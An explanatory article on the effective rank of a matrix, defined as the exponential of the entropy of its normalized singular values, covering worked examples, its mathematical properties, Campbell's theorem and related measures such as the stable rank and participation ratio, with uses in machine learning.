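# Effective rank: the entropy of a matrix's singular values and its uses in machine learning

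## What the effective rank is

The effective rank of a matrix measures how many directions the matrix uses to a substantial degree. The ordinary rank is always a whole number and counts a barely used direction the same as a dominant one. The effective rank takes the strength of each direction into account, so it can fall anywhere between one and the ordinary rank. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, named it and defined it as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the matrix's singular values, after scaling those values to sum to one.

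Two signal processing researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne introduced the effective rank to solve a problem unrelated to machine learning. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to judge sets of word embeddings, to test whether training drifts towards low-rank solutions, and to measure how widely a network's internal representations spread over the available directions.

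### Matrices, singular values and rank

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and you can read it in two ways. The simpler way is as a table of data, with one row per item and one column per measurement. For example, a model represents a word, an image or some other input as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. If the embeddings of 10,000 words have 300 numbers each, stacking them as rows gives a data matrix with 10,000 rows and 300 columns.

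A matrix is also a linear map, a rule that turns one vector into another by multiplication. Neural networks consist largely of such maps, since each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix with adjustable entries. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes those entries in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error fastest.

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The amounts of stretch are the matrix's singular values, written σ1, σ2 and so on in decreasing order, and the full list of them is its spectrum. In two dimensions, the matrix turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse, and the singular values are the ellipse's long and short radii.

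Each singular value of a data matrix corresponds to a direction in the space that has one axis per column. Its square is the sum of the squared coordinates of all the rows along that direction. If the rows of a 300-column table all lie close to a plane through the origin, two of its singular values are large and the rest are small.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. It equals the dimension of the space of possible outputs, because the matrix maps any direction with singular value zero to the zero vector. A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0 has rank 3. If the 0 were 0.001, the rank would be 4, though the two matrices would do almost the same thing to any vector. Matrices that come from measurement or training almost never have singular values of exactly zero, because a little noise in the entries normally makes every zero singular value slightly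 positive. The rank is then the highest that the shape of the matrix allows.

### The definition

Shannon entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced for the study of messages, takes a list of shares p1, p2, … that add up to one and returns a single number:

H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + …)

The logarithms are natural, and a share of zero contributes nothing. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, describes entropy as the amount of uncertainty about the outcome of an experiment whose possible results have probabilities p1, p2 and so on. It is zero when one result is certain and largest when all results are equally likely. Singular values are not probabilities, but dividing each by their total gives non-negative numbers that sum to one, which is all the formula needs.

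The computation has four steps, which a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 can illustrate.

1. Find the singular values: 4, 2, 1, 1.
2. Divide each by their sum, which is 8. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares. The largest contributes 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, the next 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347, and the two small ones 0.125 × 2.079 = 0.260 each. The total is 1.213.
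4. Exponentiate: e to the power 1.213 is 3.36.

So the matrix has rank 4 and effective rank 3.36. Two other matrices whose singular values also sum to 8 have the lowest and highest possible effective ranks.

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Effective rank | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.213 | 3.36 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 | 4 |

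If only one singular value is nonzero, the effective rank is 1. If all four are equal, it is 4, the same as the ordinary rank. The effective rank doesn't depend on the total of 8, because the division in the second step removes the scale of the matrix. Singular values of 40, 20, 10 and 10 would also give 3.36.

The two matrices that differ only in a singular value of 0.001 have nearly the same effective rank. It is 2.600 for singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0, and 2.604 for 4, 2, 1 and 0.001.

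Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference between the two ranks with two strongly correlated random variables. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so that a scatter plot of them would form a thin streak along a diagonal. Their covariance matrix, which contains their variances and a measure of how they vary together, has singular values 1.99 and 0.01. Its rank is 2 because the correlation is not perfect, but its effective rank is about 1.03.

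### Why exponentiate the entropy

The entropy alone orders the three matrices in the table correctly. The last step, exponentiation, converts the entropy to a number of directions. If k shares are all equal, each is 1/k and contributes (1/k) log k to the entropy, for a total of log k. Exponentiating then gives k, the number of directions.

Ecologists met the same issue when they measured species diversity. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Almost anyone would call the larger community twice as diverse, but their entropies, with logarithms to base two, are 3 and 4. Jost instead uses the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy as the community. This number is the exponential of the entropy, which is 8 for the first community and 16 for the second. Jost traces the term "effective number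 of species" to MacArthur in 1965. In *Diversity and evenness* (1973), Hill placed the total number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index on one continuum of such effective numbers.

The same argument applies to matrices, with singular directions in place of species. An entropy of 1.213 lies between log 3 (1.099) and log 4 (1.386), and a perfectly even spectrum with that entropy would need 3.36 directions. No matrix has a fractional number of directions, so the figure is an equivalence rather than a count. Del Giudice (2020) explains effective dimensionality in statistical data the same way. A set of correlated variables has the same effective dimensionality as some number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance, and that number need not be whole.

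Like a count, the effective rank doubles when a matrix is duplicated. Jost describes this property, which Hill introduced, for an effective number of species. The number should double if every species is split into two equal groups, such as males and females, and each group is treated as its own species. The matrix equivalent is to place two copies of a matrix as blocks on the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere, so that every singular value appears twice. The rank then goes from 4 to 8 and the effective rank from 3.36 to 6.73, while the entropy rises only from 1.213 to 1.906.

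The exponential of the entropy can also be seen as an average, as Campbell (1966) worked out for probability distributions in general in *Exponential Entropy as a Measure of Extent of a Distribution*. In the running example, the reciprocals of the shares are 2, 4, 8 and 8. A direction with share 1/8 can be thought of as one of eight equal directions. If each reciprocal is weighted by the corresponding share, the ordinary average is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the rank, because each share cancels against its reciprocal. The weighted geometric average, which multiplies powers instead of adding products, is 2^0.5 × 4^0.25 × 8^0.125 × 8^0.125 = 3.36, the effective rank.

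A geometric average is never larger than the ordinary one, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Campbell objected that the plain count gives improbable outcomes the same weight as probable ones. The geometric average reduces the effect of the very large reciprocals that tiny shares produce, so a singular value of 0.001 hardly changes the effective rank.

### The problem behind the measure

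Roy and Vetterli started from signal processing tasks in which a parameter is unknown, but its correct value is known to make a certain matrix lose rank. Examples include finding the offsets between several sets of samples of the same signal and locating heat sources. The natural approach is to vary the parameter until the rank drops.

Numerical methods such as gradient descent cannot carry out that plan. They look for small changes in the parameter that improve the result, but a small change nearly always leaves the rank unchanged. The rank drops only at isolated values of the parameter, with no slope leading to them to guide the search.

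Someone who knows that the rank should fall to N usually minimises the (N + 1)th singular value instead of the rank itself, because that value varies continuously. Roy and Vetterli object that this method is very sensitive to noise, requires knowing the minimum rank in advance, and ignores the rest of the spectrum. The effective rank also varies continuously, and it can be used without knowing N in advance.

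A small matrix of theirs shows how the two ranks differ. Four variables are arranged in a ring, each with correlation ρ to its two neighbours and ρ² to the variable opposite. The singular values of the correlation matrix are (1 + |ρ|)², 1 − ρ² twice, and (1 − |ρ|)². At ρ = 0 all four equal 1 and both ranks are 4. As ρ grows, the effective rank falls steadily, to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, while the ordinary rank stays at 4 until it drops to 1 at ρ = 1. An algorithm searching for the point where the matrix degenerates could therefore follow the decrease in effective rank, but the ordinary rank would give it no direction.

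Their practical test came from *Tomographic Approach for Parametric Estimation of Local Diffusive Sources* (Jovanović, Sbaiz and Vetterli, 2007), a paper on reconstructing a field such as temperature from a few measurements. Suppose that K small sources each release some heat at the same unknown moment, and the heat from each spreads into a bell-shaped bump. Adding up the temperature along parallel lines through the region gives a one-dimensional profile that is a sum of K bell curves of equal width. The width depends on the time since the release, which is the missing parameter.

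The method takes 2K + 1 evenly spaced samples of this profile and multiplies sample number n by α to the power n². The correct α is exp(L²/4κt), where L is the spacing between samples, κ the diffusion constant and t the time since the release. With this α, the multiplication cancels the squared term in the exponent of every bell curve, leaving an ordinary exponential. The method then arranges the corrected samples in a square matrix with K + 1 rows, constant along its diagonals. Each exponential contributes a matrix of rank one, so K of them add up to a matrix of rank K, one short of full. A wrong α leaves some of the squared term in place, and the matrix generally keeps its full rank. The method therefore finds the release time by searching for the α at which the matrix loses full rank.

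Jovanović and colleagues report that searching directly for the α that minimises the smallest eigenvalue "proves to be very unstable", so they minimised the effective rank instead. Their effective rank uses eigenvalues in place of singular values.

For two sources, which give a matrix with three rows, Roy and Vetterli plotted the smallest singular value and the effective rank against α between 1 and 1.1. Without noise, both reached their minimum at the correct value, about 1.04, and the effective rank's minimum was sharper. This is probably because the entropy term −p log p becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero, so the effective rank falls rapidly where a singular value vanishes. When they added noise with 1/100,000 of the signal's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels), the smallest singular value no longer had a usable minimum near 1.04, but the effective rank still did.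 Jovanović and colleagues made the same comparison with somewhat more noise, at 45 decibels, and got the same result.

These demonstrations are limited evidence because each paper shows one simulated case per noise level, not an error rate over many random trials, and because Vetterli co-wrote both. Roy and Vetterli's conference poster adds a case from super-resolution, which combines several coarse sets of samples into one finer set. It plots both criteria as surfaces over two unknown offsets but gives no accuracy numbers.

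More generally, a matrix can have a lower effective rank than another without having a lower rank. A matrix with singular values 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 4 and an effective rank of 1.22, while one with 2, 2, 2 and 0 has rank 3 and an effective rank of 3. Minimising the effective rank favours the first, although only the second has lost rank. Effective rank can stand in for rank when, as in the heat problem, the parameter value that makes the matrix degenerate also makes its spectrum most uneven.

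L. L. Campbell arrived at the quantity corresponding to effective rank in 1960, while studying how many coefficients are needed to represent a random signal, and called it the coefficient rate. Roy and Vetterli acknowledged this result, which they said had "largely gone unnoticed", and described their own main contribution as interpreting the quantity as a rank. They also suggested that it could help assess how much is lost when reducing the dimensions of a data set, which is close to its later use in machine learning.

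Recent papers still use the original definition. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) computes the effective rank of a language model's weight matrices and averages it, counting larger matrices more, to predict how much compression will degrade the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies it to three kinds of matrices in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models: the weights, the gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights), and the covariance matrix of the features that the network computes from its inputs.

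Papers use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) reports three, only one of which is the exponential of an entropy. Readers should therefore check the formula behind an effective rank before comparing it with any other.

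## What the number guarantees and how it can be interpreted

Adding a column to a matrix can lower its effective rank, and an invertible change of coordinates can alter it, though neither is true of the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli proved four properties of the effective rank, one of them only for a restricted class of matrices. They also used an earlier theorem of Campbell's to interpret the effective rank as a count of significant dimensions.

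### The four properties

The effective rank of a nonzero matrix is at least 1 and at most its rank. Each share p is at most 1, so each term −p log p is at least 0, which makes the entropy at least 0 and its exponential at least 1. The upper limit holds because the effective rank is the weighted geometric mean of the reciprocals of the nonzero shares, with the shares as weights, and the rank is the corresponding arithmetic mean, which is never smaller.

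Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, prove a better lower limit, the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. It holds because no share exceeds p1, so the reciprocal of every share is at least 1/p1, and so is the average of the reciprocals. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 the limit is 8/4 = 2, so we know without computing a logarithm that the effective rank is between 2 and 4. One large value can lower the effective rank considerably. In their examples, a spectrum with one 5 and nine 1s has an effective rank of 7.9, and replacing the 5 with 30 lowers it to about 2.85.

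**Scaling and transposition.** Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant scales all its singular values by the same factor, so their shares and the effective rank stay the same. Transposing the matrix (swapping rows and columns) doesn't change its singular values, so a data matrix has the same effective rank whether it stores items as rows or as columns.

Rotating a whole set of embeddings together doesn't change its effective rank, and neither does shuffling its rows or columns. Effective rank depends only on the singular values of the matrix A, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Here Aᵀ is the transpose, and an eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. If U is a rotation, then (UA)(UA)ᵀ = U(AAᵀ)Uᵀ, which is the same map in rotated coordinates and so has the same eigenvalues. Rotating on the other side of A makes no difference either,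 because A and Aᵀ have the same nonzero singular values. Multiplying a single row by a nonzero constant or adding one row to another keeps the rank but generally changes the effective rank.

**Sums.** If A and B are positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, as covariance matrices are), the effective rank of A + B is at most the effective rank of A plus that of B. The singular values of such a matrix are its eigenvalues, and they add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Let a and b be these sums for A and B, let λ = a/(a + b), and let H_A and H_B be the entropies of A and B. The proof has three steps.

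1. Put the singular values of A and B in one list and divide them all by a + b. The entropy of this pooled list is H = λ(H_A − log λ) + (1 − λ)(H_B − log(1 − λ)).
2. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials. Here the factors λ and 1 − λ cancel, which leaves e^H ≤ e^(H_A) + e^(H_B). The right-hand side is the sum of the two effective ranks.
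3. The spectrum of A + B has the same total as the pooled list and is at least as uneven. A more uneven list has a lower entropy, so the effective rank of A + B is at most e^H.

Only the claim about unevenness in step 3 needs more explanation. The k largest values in the pooled list belong to k directions, some from A and some from B, which span a space of at most k dimensions. Neither matrix contributes a negative amount along any direction, so the trace of A + B restricted to this space is at least the sum of those k values. The k largest singular values of A + B sum to the largest trace that A + B can have on any k-dimensional space, so their sum is at least that of the k pooled values.

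The covariance matrix of the sum of two uncorrelated random vectors is the sum of their covariance matrices. Adding uncorrelated noise of effective rank 5 to a signal of effective rank 10 therefore gives data of effective rank at most 15. Noise along a single direction adds at most 1.

### The correlation example in detail

In Roy and Vetterli's example, four variables form a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. The effective rank of their 4×4 correlation matrix is easy to calculate because, apart from the order of the rows and columns, the matrix is the Kronecker product of a 2×2 matrix with itself. This product replaces each entry of the 2×2 matrix with that entry times the whole matrix. The 2×2 matrix is the correlation matrix of just two variables, with 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, and its singular values are 1 + |ρ| and 1 − |ρ|.

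Multiplying each singular value of one matrix by each singular value of another gives the singular values of their Kronecker product. The shares multiply in the same way, so the entropies add and the effective ranks multiply. The effective rank of the 4×4 matrix is therefore the square of the effective rank of the 2×2 matrix.

| ρ | Singular values of the 4×4 matrix | Effective rank, 2×2 | Effective rank, 4×4 | Rank, 4×4 |
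|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.61, 0.19, 0.19, 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 3.9601, 0.0199, 0.0199, 0.0001 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 4 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Sums of matrices in general

The ordinary rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, for any two matrices of the same shape. Roy and Vetterli left open whether the effective rank obeys the same rule outside the positive semidefinite case. It does not. Write diag(…) for a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose singular values are the absolute values of those numbers. Let

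A = diag(1001, 1, 1, 1) and B = diag(−1000, 0, 0, 0).

The effective rank of A is about 1.02, because nearly all of its total lies in one direction, and the effective rank of B is 1. Their sum, diag(1, 1, 1, 1), has effective rank 4. The large entries cancel to leave 1, so the three small entries, which made up 0.3% of A's total, make up three quarters of the new total. The proof for positive semidefinite matrices fails here because the total for A + B is 4, not the sum of the totals for A and B, which are 1004 and 1000.

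*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives an example in which the stable rank of a sum exceeds the sum of the stable ranks. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. In the 4×4 case, the matrices are diag(α, 2, 2, 2) and diag(−α, −1, −1, −1), and their sum is diag(0, 1, 1, 1). The same pair is a counterexample for the effective rank. With α = 1000, the two matrices have effective ranks of about 1.04 and 1.02, while their sum has an effective rank of 3.

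This kind of cancellation can occur in a neural network. A trained weight matrix is the starting matrix plus the total change made during training, and the change can be negative where the starting weights were positive. So even if both parts have a low effective rank, the trained matrix may not.

### Other departures from the rank

Adding a direction to a matrix can lower its effective rank. Singular values of 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 3, but 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.18, because the new singular value makes up almost all of the sum. Conversely, deleting a column can raise the effective rank, in this example from 1.18 to 3. Ipsen and Saibaba showed that deleting a column can also raise the stable rank.

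A new direction can raise or lower the effective rank, depending on the size of its singular value. If a spectrum has effective rank E, one extra singular value can raise it to at most E + 1, which happens when the new value makes up 1/(E + 1) of the new total. For example, adding a fourth singular value of 1 to the spectrum 1, 1, 1 raises the effective rank from 3 to 4. A larger value raises it by less, and a value above about 4.7 lowers it below 3.

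An invertible change of coordinates can also alter the effective rank. Suppose a data matrix has four orthogonal columns of equal norm, so its effective rank is 4. Converting one column from metres to centimetres makes its entries 100 times larger and lowers the effective rank to 1.18, although the table contains the same information. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a square matrix by a suitable invertible one can raise its stable rank to the full rank or bring it as close to 1 as desired. Their constructions do the same to the effective rank, because they make the singular values either all equal or dominated by a single value.

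The rank of AB is never larger than the rank of A or of B, but its effective rank can be larger than the effective rank of either. For example, diag(1, 1, 1, 100) has an effective rank of 1.18 and diag(1, 1, 1, 0.01) has 3.06, while their product, diag(1, 1, 1, 1), has 4. This matters for networks that multiply several weight matrices together, because the product can have a high effective rank even when one of the matrices has a low one.

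### Continuity and small singular values

The effective rank is continuous, meaning a small enough change in a matrix changes it only slightly. Thibeault and colleagues cite a consequence of Weyl's theorem that explains this. Adding a matrix R changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of R, so a small enough R changes the shares and their entropy only slightly. *A Different Angle on Quantum Uncertainty (Measure Angle)* (2019) lists continuity among the requirements for an effective count, and the exponential of the entropy meets it for lists of any fixed length.

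The effective rank is continuous for a fixed number of singular values, but the larger the matrix, the smaller its tail values must be to have little effect on it. For example, a large matrix with one singular value of 1 and the rest zero has an effective rank of 1. If 10,000 of the zeros become 0.0001, the effective rank rises to 200, because the small values together total 1, half of the new sum. If they shrink to 0.0000001 each, it falls back to 1.02. The stable rank of the matrix with effective rank 200 is only 1.0001, because squaring makes the small values negligible.

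Continuity also doesn't limit how fast the effective rank changes. Next to a singular value of 1, a second one of 0.001 raises the effective rank by 0.0079, about 8 times its own size, and a second one of 0.000001 raises it by about 15 times its own size. This ratio grows without limit as the small value approaches zero. The square root of the stable rank has a stronger guarantee. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that it is well-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the matrix cannot change it disproportionately.

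### Campbell's theorem

Roy and Vetterli adapt Campbell's 1960 theorem on representing random signals to matrices as follows.

1. Take a random vector with M entries and mean zero whose covariance matrix has the same singular values as the matrix of interest. Along its principal directions it has M uncorrelated coefficients, whose variances are σ1 to σM.
2. Draw R independent copies and multiply them together, taking one entry from each copy in every possible combination. The resulting array has M^R entries. It also has M^R coefficients, one for each way of choosing a principal direction in every copy. The variance of each coefficient is the product of the R singular values chosen.
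3. Keep the K coefficients with the largest variances and drop the others. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the total, is the sum of the shares of the dropped coefficients.
4. As R grows, it is possible to choose K so that this error tends to zero while K^(1/R), the number of coefficients per copy, tends to the effective rank.

The theorem follows from an argument that Shannon used for long messages. Each coefficient's share is a product of R shares from the original list, so it equals the probability of getting a particular sequence of directions in R independent draws, where each direction comes up with probability equal to its share. The logarithm of this probability is a sum of R independent terms, each with average −H. For large R, the law of large numbers makes the sum close to −RH for nearly every sequence drawn. Nearly all the variance therefore belongs to coefficients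 with a share of roughly e^(−RH). Since the shares add up to 1, there are roughly e^(RH) such coefficients, a factor of e^H per copy.

Convergence to the limit is slow. For example, the shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 have effective rank 3.36. If an error of 10% is acceptable, a single copy needs all four coefficients, because dropping even the smallest leaves out 12.5%. Ten copies have 1,048,576 coefficients, of which the largest 294,000 or so are enough, and the tenth root of 294,000 is 3.52. For a thousand copies, the thousandth root of the number needed is about 3.43.

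Campbell derived the same number in the 1966 paper without an error threshold. The derivation averages the m-th root of 1/P, where P is the probability of the whole sequence of results when an experiment is repeated m times. For the same four shares, this average is 4 when m = 1 (the number of outcomes), 3.66 when m = 2 and 3.42 when m = 10, and it approaches 3.36 as m grows.

Campbell's original theorem was about stationary signals, whose statistical properties do not change over time. For such a signal, the covariance matrix of M successive samples is constant along its diagonals. Roy and Vetterli show that its effective rank divided by M approaches Campbell's coefficient rate as M grows. The rate depends only on how the signal's power is distributed over frequencies. It is 1 if all frequencies have equal power, and lower if the power is concentrated in a narrow band. *Coefficient rate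 and lossy source coding* (Yang, Gibson and He, 2005) supports Campbell's interpretation with two new derivations, one of which connects the rate more closely to the signal's bandwidth.

### What the theorem does not say

Campbell's theorem describes many copies of a matrix taken together, so an effective rank of 200 doesn't guarantee that 200 components are enough to reconstruct the data. The smallest sufficient K gives the same limit for any fixed error between 0% and 100%, so we can't use the limit to determine how much error a given number of components would leave in a single matrix.

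The effective rank can be far from the number of components needed for a given accuracy. The spectrum with one value of 1 and 10,000 values of 0.0001 has an effective rank of 200. If we treat the singular values as variances, as the theorem does, the 200 largest hold only 51% of the total, and holding 90% takes 8,001 components. The effective rank can also be larger than the number of components needed. If one direction holds 90% of the total and a million others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 5.5, but one component is enough for an error of 10%. An error of 5% requires about half a million components.

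Campbell noted the same weakness for probability distributions. In an example from the 1966 paper, half of the probability lies evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the other half lies in an interval of length 1/(2n) next to zero. The exponential of the entropy is 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000, even though half of the probability is spread over a length of 0.5. Campbell concluded that this measure seems "too sensitive to the presence of sharp peaks" and suggested that some measure between it and the full range might be more useful. Someone who needs the number of components for a particular error should add up the shares of the variance, from the largest down, until the remainder is small enough.

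### Singular values as variances

Campbell's derivation treats the singular values as variances, so the theorem applies directly to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are variances. The singular values of a data matrix are not variances. If the matrix is centred (the average row has been subtracted from every row), they are proportional to standard deviations, because the variance along a principal direction is the squared singular value divided by the number of rows.

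Roy and Vetterli's version of the theorem still works for a data matrix, but it uses an artificial random vector whose variances are proportional to the standard deviations of the data. To apply Campbell's reading to the data itself, one has to square the singular values and then divide by the sum of the squares. More generally, one can raise the singular values to any power γ before normalizing them. The original definition uses γ = 1, and Campbell's reading of a data matrix requires γ = 2. Thibeault and colleagues mention the squared version under the name "stable erank" but do not use it.

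Effective rank can be very different when computed from the squared singular values instead of the singular values themselves. For a centred data matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the original definition, which uses the unsquared values, gives 3.36. The squares, 16, 4, 1 and 1, give 2.28, and this is the number to which Campbell's theorem applies.

The range, scaling and rotation properties hold for every positive γ, because their proofs also work with the new shares. If X and Y are data matrices whose columns represent the same features, stacking one on top of the other gives a matrix Z with ZᵀZ = XᵀX + YᵀY. Both XᵀX and YᵀY are positive semidefinite, and the singular values of XᵀX are the squared singular values of X. The property of sums therefore implies that, with γ = 2, the effective rank of Z is at most the sum of the effective ranks of X and Y.

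## Choosing between the effective rank and its variants

Suppose a matrix has 10 singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01. Its effective rank is about 197. If we square the singular values and divide by the sum of the squares, the same formula gives about 11. Both figures are correct, but squaring gives the 990 small values less weight. If we regard those values as noise, 197 is misleading.

### The exponent γ

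With an exponent γ on each singular value, the share of direction i is

p_i = σ_i^γ / (σ_1^γ + σ_2^γ + …)

One variant raises the singular values to a power γ before normalizing them, and the remaining steps stay the same. *Effective Rank of a Matrix*, a blog post on kexue.fm, says that both γ = 1 and γ = 2 are common in the literature, and its author used γ = 2 for the language model Moonlight. Researchers have also tuned γ, for instance when they tested a powered effective rank on word embeddings.

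| γ | Singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Ten of 1 and 990 of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 882 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 197 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 10.0 |

At γ = 1 the 990 small values sum to 9.9, almost as much as the ten large ones, so they get about half the weight. At γ = 2 their squares sum to only 0.099, about 1% of the total. With k large values of 1 and m small values of ε, the small ones matter little only when m × ε^γ is far below k. In this example, ε must be well below 0.01 at γ = 1, or well below 0.1 at γ = 2. Squaring therefore tolerates more noise, but if the small values were 0.1, their squares would be 0.01, and the result at γ = 2 would be 197 again.

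As γ goes to 0, every nonzero singular value approaches 1 and the result approaches the ordinary rank. Roy and Vetterli made an equivalent remark in 2007. As γ grows without limit, the shares of all but the largest singular values go to 0, and the result approaches the number of values tied for largest, which is 10 in the noise example and 1 in the other.

The numbers in the table fall from top to bottom, and they do so for any spectrum. Raising γ from 1 to 2 turns a ratio of 4 between two singular values into a ratio of 16, so share always moves from smaller values to larger ones. A more uneven list has a lower entropy. A little calculus gives the exact rate:

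1. Let Z be the sum of the σ^γ, and let m be the average of log σ, with each direction weighted by its share. The entropy is log Z − γm.
2. When γ increases, log Z grows at rate m, and m grows at rate V, the weighted variance of log σ.
3. The entropy therefore changes at rate m − m − γV = −γV.

A variance is never negative, so the entropy never rises, and it stays constant only if all the nonzero singular values are equal.

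The right γ depends first on which matrix we have. To weight directions by variance, we use γ = 1 on a covariance matrix but γ = 2 on a centred data matrix, because the covariance eigenvalues are already proportional to the squared singular values of the data. Using γ = 2 on the covariance matrix is equivalent to using γ = 4 on the data, which is probably unintended. For a centred data matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, this gives an effective rank of 1.31.

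A similar argument supports γ = 2 for weight matrices. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, points out that when a layer with weight matrix W receives isotropic inputs (equal variance in every direction), its outputs have covariance WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W. The effective rank with γ = 2 therefore measures how the layer spreads its output. When the inputs are not isotropic, the matrix to examine is W times the square root of the input covariance.

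The case for γ = 1 on a data matrix is that weak directions may still be useful. A direction with a hundredth of the largest standard deviation has a ten-thousandth of the variance, but a later layer can multiply it by 100 and use it like any other. This matters only if the weak direction contains signal, which we can't determine from the spectrum alone.

γ = 1 also suits a search for the point where a matrix loses rank, as in the heat-source problem, because squaring would flatten the sharp minimum that made the search work. Next to a singular value of 1, a second one of 0.001 adds only about 0.000015 at γ = 2, against 0.0079 at γ = 1.

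### The main alternatives

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. Equivalently, it is one divided by the sum of the squared shares at γ = 2. If two directions are drawn at random, each with probability equal to its share, the sum of the squared shares is the chance of drawing the same direction twice. With k equal directions that chance is 1/k, so the participation ratio is k. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) also writes the participation ratio as the rank divided by 1 + s²/μ², where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the nonzero squared singular values. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the squares have mean 5.5 and variance 38.25, so the participation ratio is 4/2.26 = 1.77.

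The stable rank is another alternative. Some authors also use the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) divided by the largest singular value, which is a lower bound on the effective rank. A threshold count is the number of singular values needed, from the largest down, to reach a chosen fraction of their total.

| Measure | Singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Ten of 1 and 990 of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
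| Rank | 4 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank (γ = 1) | 3.36 | 197 |
| Entropy form at γ = 2 | 2.28 | 11.1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 10.2 |
| Stable rank | 1.38 | 10.1 |
| Nuclear norm over largest singular value | 2 | 19.9 |
| Count holding 99% of the sum | 4 | 981 |
| Count holding 99% of the sum of squares | 4 | 10 |

The kexue.fm post argues that the effective rank is usually close to the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. Its reasoning is that the effective rank equals the nuclear norm divided by a weighted geometric average of the singular values, and the largest values dominate that average. The approximation is tolerable for singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, where the average is 2.38 and the largest value is 4. It fails in the noise example, where the average is only 0.10 because half the weight is on values of 0.01, and the two measures differ by a factor of ten.

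Threshold counts have a different weakness, which is that a small change in the threshold can change the count a lot. In the noise example, ten values hold 99.0% of the sum of squares, so a 99% threshold gives 10, but a 99.9% threshold gives 900. Threshold counts also fall short of the full rank when the spectrum is flat, as kexue.fm notes. A 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has 1,000 equal singular values, but a 99% threshold gives 990. For this reason, *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, which uses a threshold count on the squares as its main measure, also reports the entropy form and the stable rank, neither of which needs a threshold.

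Thibeault and colleagues list other counts that try to separate signal from noise. One, borrowed from matrix denoising, counts the singular values above a cut-off proportional to the median singular value. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median. In the noise example the cut-off is 0.029, and 10 singular values exceed it. A method like this is better suited to finding how many directions rise above the noise, because no choice of γ counts them directly.

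### One family

The rank, the entropy form, the participation ratio and the stable rank belong to a single family when we apply them to the same shares. Ecologists call its members Hill numbers, after Hill. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p_1^q + p_2^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares. At q = 0 every term is 1, so D_0 counts the nonzero shares, which gives the rank. At q = 2 the formula becomes one divided by the sum of squared shares. It breaks down at q = 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. As q goes to infinity, it approaches one divided by the largest share. With γ = 2 that limit is the stable rank, and with γ = 1 it is the nuclear norm over the largest singular value.

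The exponent γ determines the shares, and the order q, which is set separately, determines how to count them. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021) write the family this way in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, with one index for whether the shares come from σ or σ² and another for the order.

The proof of the ordering uses the earlier observation that the rank is a weighted arithmetic average of the reciprocals 1/p, and the effective rank a weighted geometric average of them. The order-2 number is their weighted harmonic average, and the order-infinity number is the smallest reciprocal. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) credits Hill with noticing that the ordering of the first three is the inequality between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The order-infinity number comes last because an average can't be below the smallest number in it.

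| Order q | Average of the reciprocals | Shares from σ (2, 4, 8, 8) | Shares from σ² (1.375, 5.5, 22, 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
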